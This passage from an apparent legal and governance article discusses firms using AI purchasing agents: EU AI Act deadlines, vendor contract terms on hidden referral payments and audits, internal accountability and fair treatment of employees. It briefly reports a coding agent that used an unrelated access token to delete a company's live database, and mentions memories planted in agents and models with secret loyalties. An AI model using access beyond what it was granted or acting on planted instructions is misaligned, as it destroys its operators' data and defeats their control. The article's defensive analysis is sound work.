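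The pump manufacturer would probably have none of these duties for its purchasing agent, because ranking foundries is not on the list, but it would have them for an agent that shortlists engineers. Six months is also short for this purpose, since both alleged virtual-currency thefts happened more than six months after hiring.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm needs to check which timetable is in force before making plans.

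A firm has its own reasons to preserve records once a dispute is likely. Welling and colleagues advise employers who suspect they have hired a North Korean worker to keep forensic logs for a later investigation, sanctions analysis or lawsuit. Agency law has long required human agents to keep accounts of the principal's money and pass on facts that matter to the work. A vendor that is not legally an agent has these duties only if its contract creates them.

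### Terms for the supplier

The manufacturer can write much of the missing loyalty into its contract. Section 8.06 is a useful model because it requires specific disclosure and consent. A purchasing vendor could promise the following:

- **Other interests.** Neither the vendor nor its affiliates receive anything that depends on which supplier the agent recommends, apart from payments listed in the contract. The vendor updates the list before accepting a new one.
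- **Changes.** The vendor gives notice before it changes the model, the standing instructions or any tool that can send data out.
- **Audit.** The manufacturer, or an independent auditor if the vendor wants to protect trade secrets, may inspect the instructions, the ranking rules and the vendor's income from bidders.
- **Records.** The vendor keeps the agent's activity records for two years and hands them over on request.
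- **Remedy.** If the vendor conceals a payment, it repays that sum and the manufacturer may leave without penalty, whether or not it can prove a loss.

A vendor can make these promises about its own conduct, but it cannot honestly guarantee that someone else's model has no secret loyalty. A vendor that offers this guarantee has probably not thought it through. A more realistic term would require the vendor to state which tests it has run and report anything it later learns. Small customers may not be able to negotiate these terms with a large supplier, but they can still ask the question about referral fees in writing, and a false answer would be useful evidence.

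### Responsibility inside the firm

The agent's registered owner should be a person with the power to stop it, because otherwise the firm has only chosen in advance whom to blame. Brinsa describes an incident in April 2026 in which a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, hit a credential problem. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the company's live database. Blaming only the engineer who started the agent would be convenient, but it would overlook whoever issued such a powerful token and left it where the agent could read it. Brinsa argues that responsibility should follow those who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

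The head of purchasing could be answerable for the purchasing agent's instructions and results, and the IT department for its access. Neither should lead an investigation into their own part. Whoever finds a suspicious payment or an suspicious entry in the agent's memory needs to know whom to tell, and the person told should decide with a lawyer when to inform the supplier. If the supplier may be involved, telling it too early could lead to the loss of evidence. Leaks of personal data can have legal reporting deadlines, so some notifications cannot wait for the investigation to finish. If a sanctioned person may have received money, Welling and colleagues suggest considering a voluntary report to the authorities.

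The employee who uses a suspicious agent may have done nothing wrong. A buyer might appear to be steering orders to a foundry only because they clicked a "Summarize with AI" button months ago. The firm can suspend the agent immediately, since software has no employment rights, and take more time to decide what to do about the employee.

US law prohibits employers from acting on national origin, race or citizenship status, even when their worry about fraud is real. Welling and colleagues recommend investigating people in similar roles in the same way, relying on objective signs such as mismatched documents or unexplained logins, and recording the factual basis for each step. When the case involves an agent, fairness also requires showing the employee the records and asking for an explanation before deciding anything, because few people can remember what their agent did on a particular day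 months earlier. If the firm has to remove the employee's access in the meantime, it can call this a precaution and keep paying them unless there is real evidence that the money is going to a sanctioned person. If the cause turns out to be a memory planted in the agent, the firm should tell everyone who heard about the suspicion.
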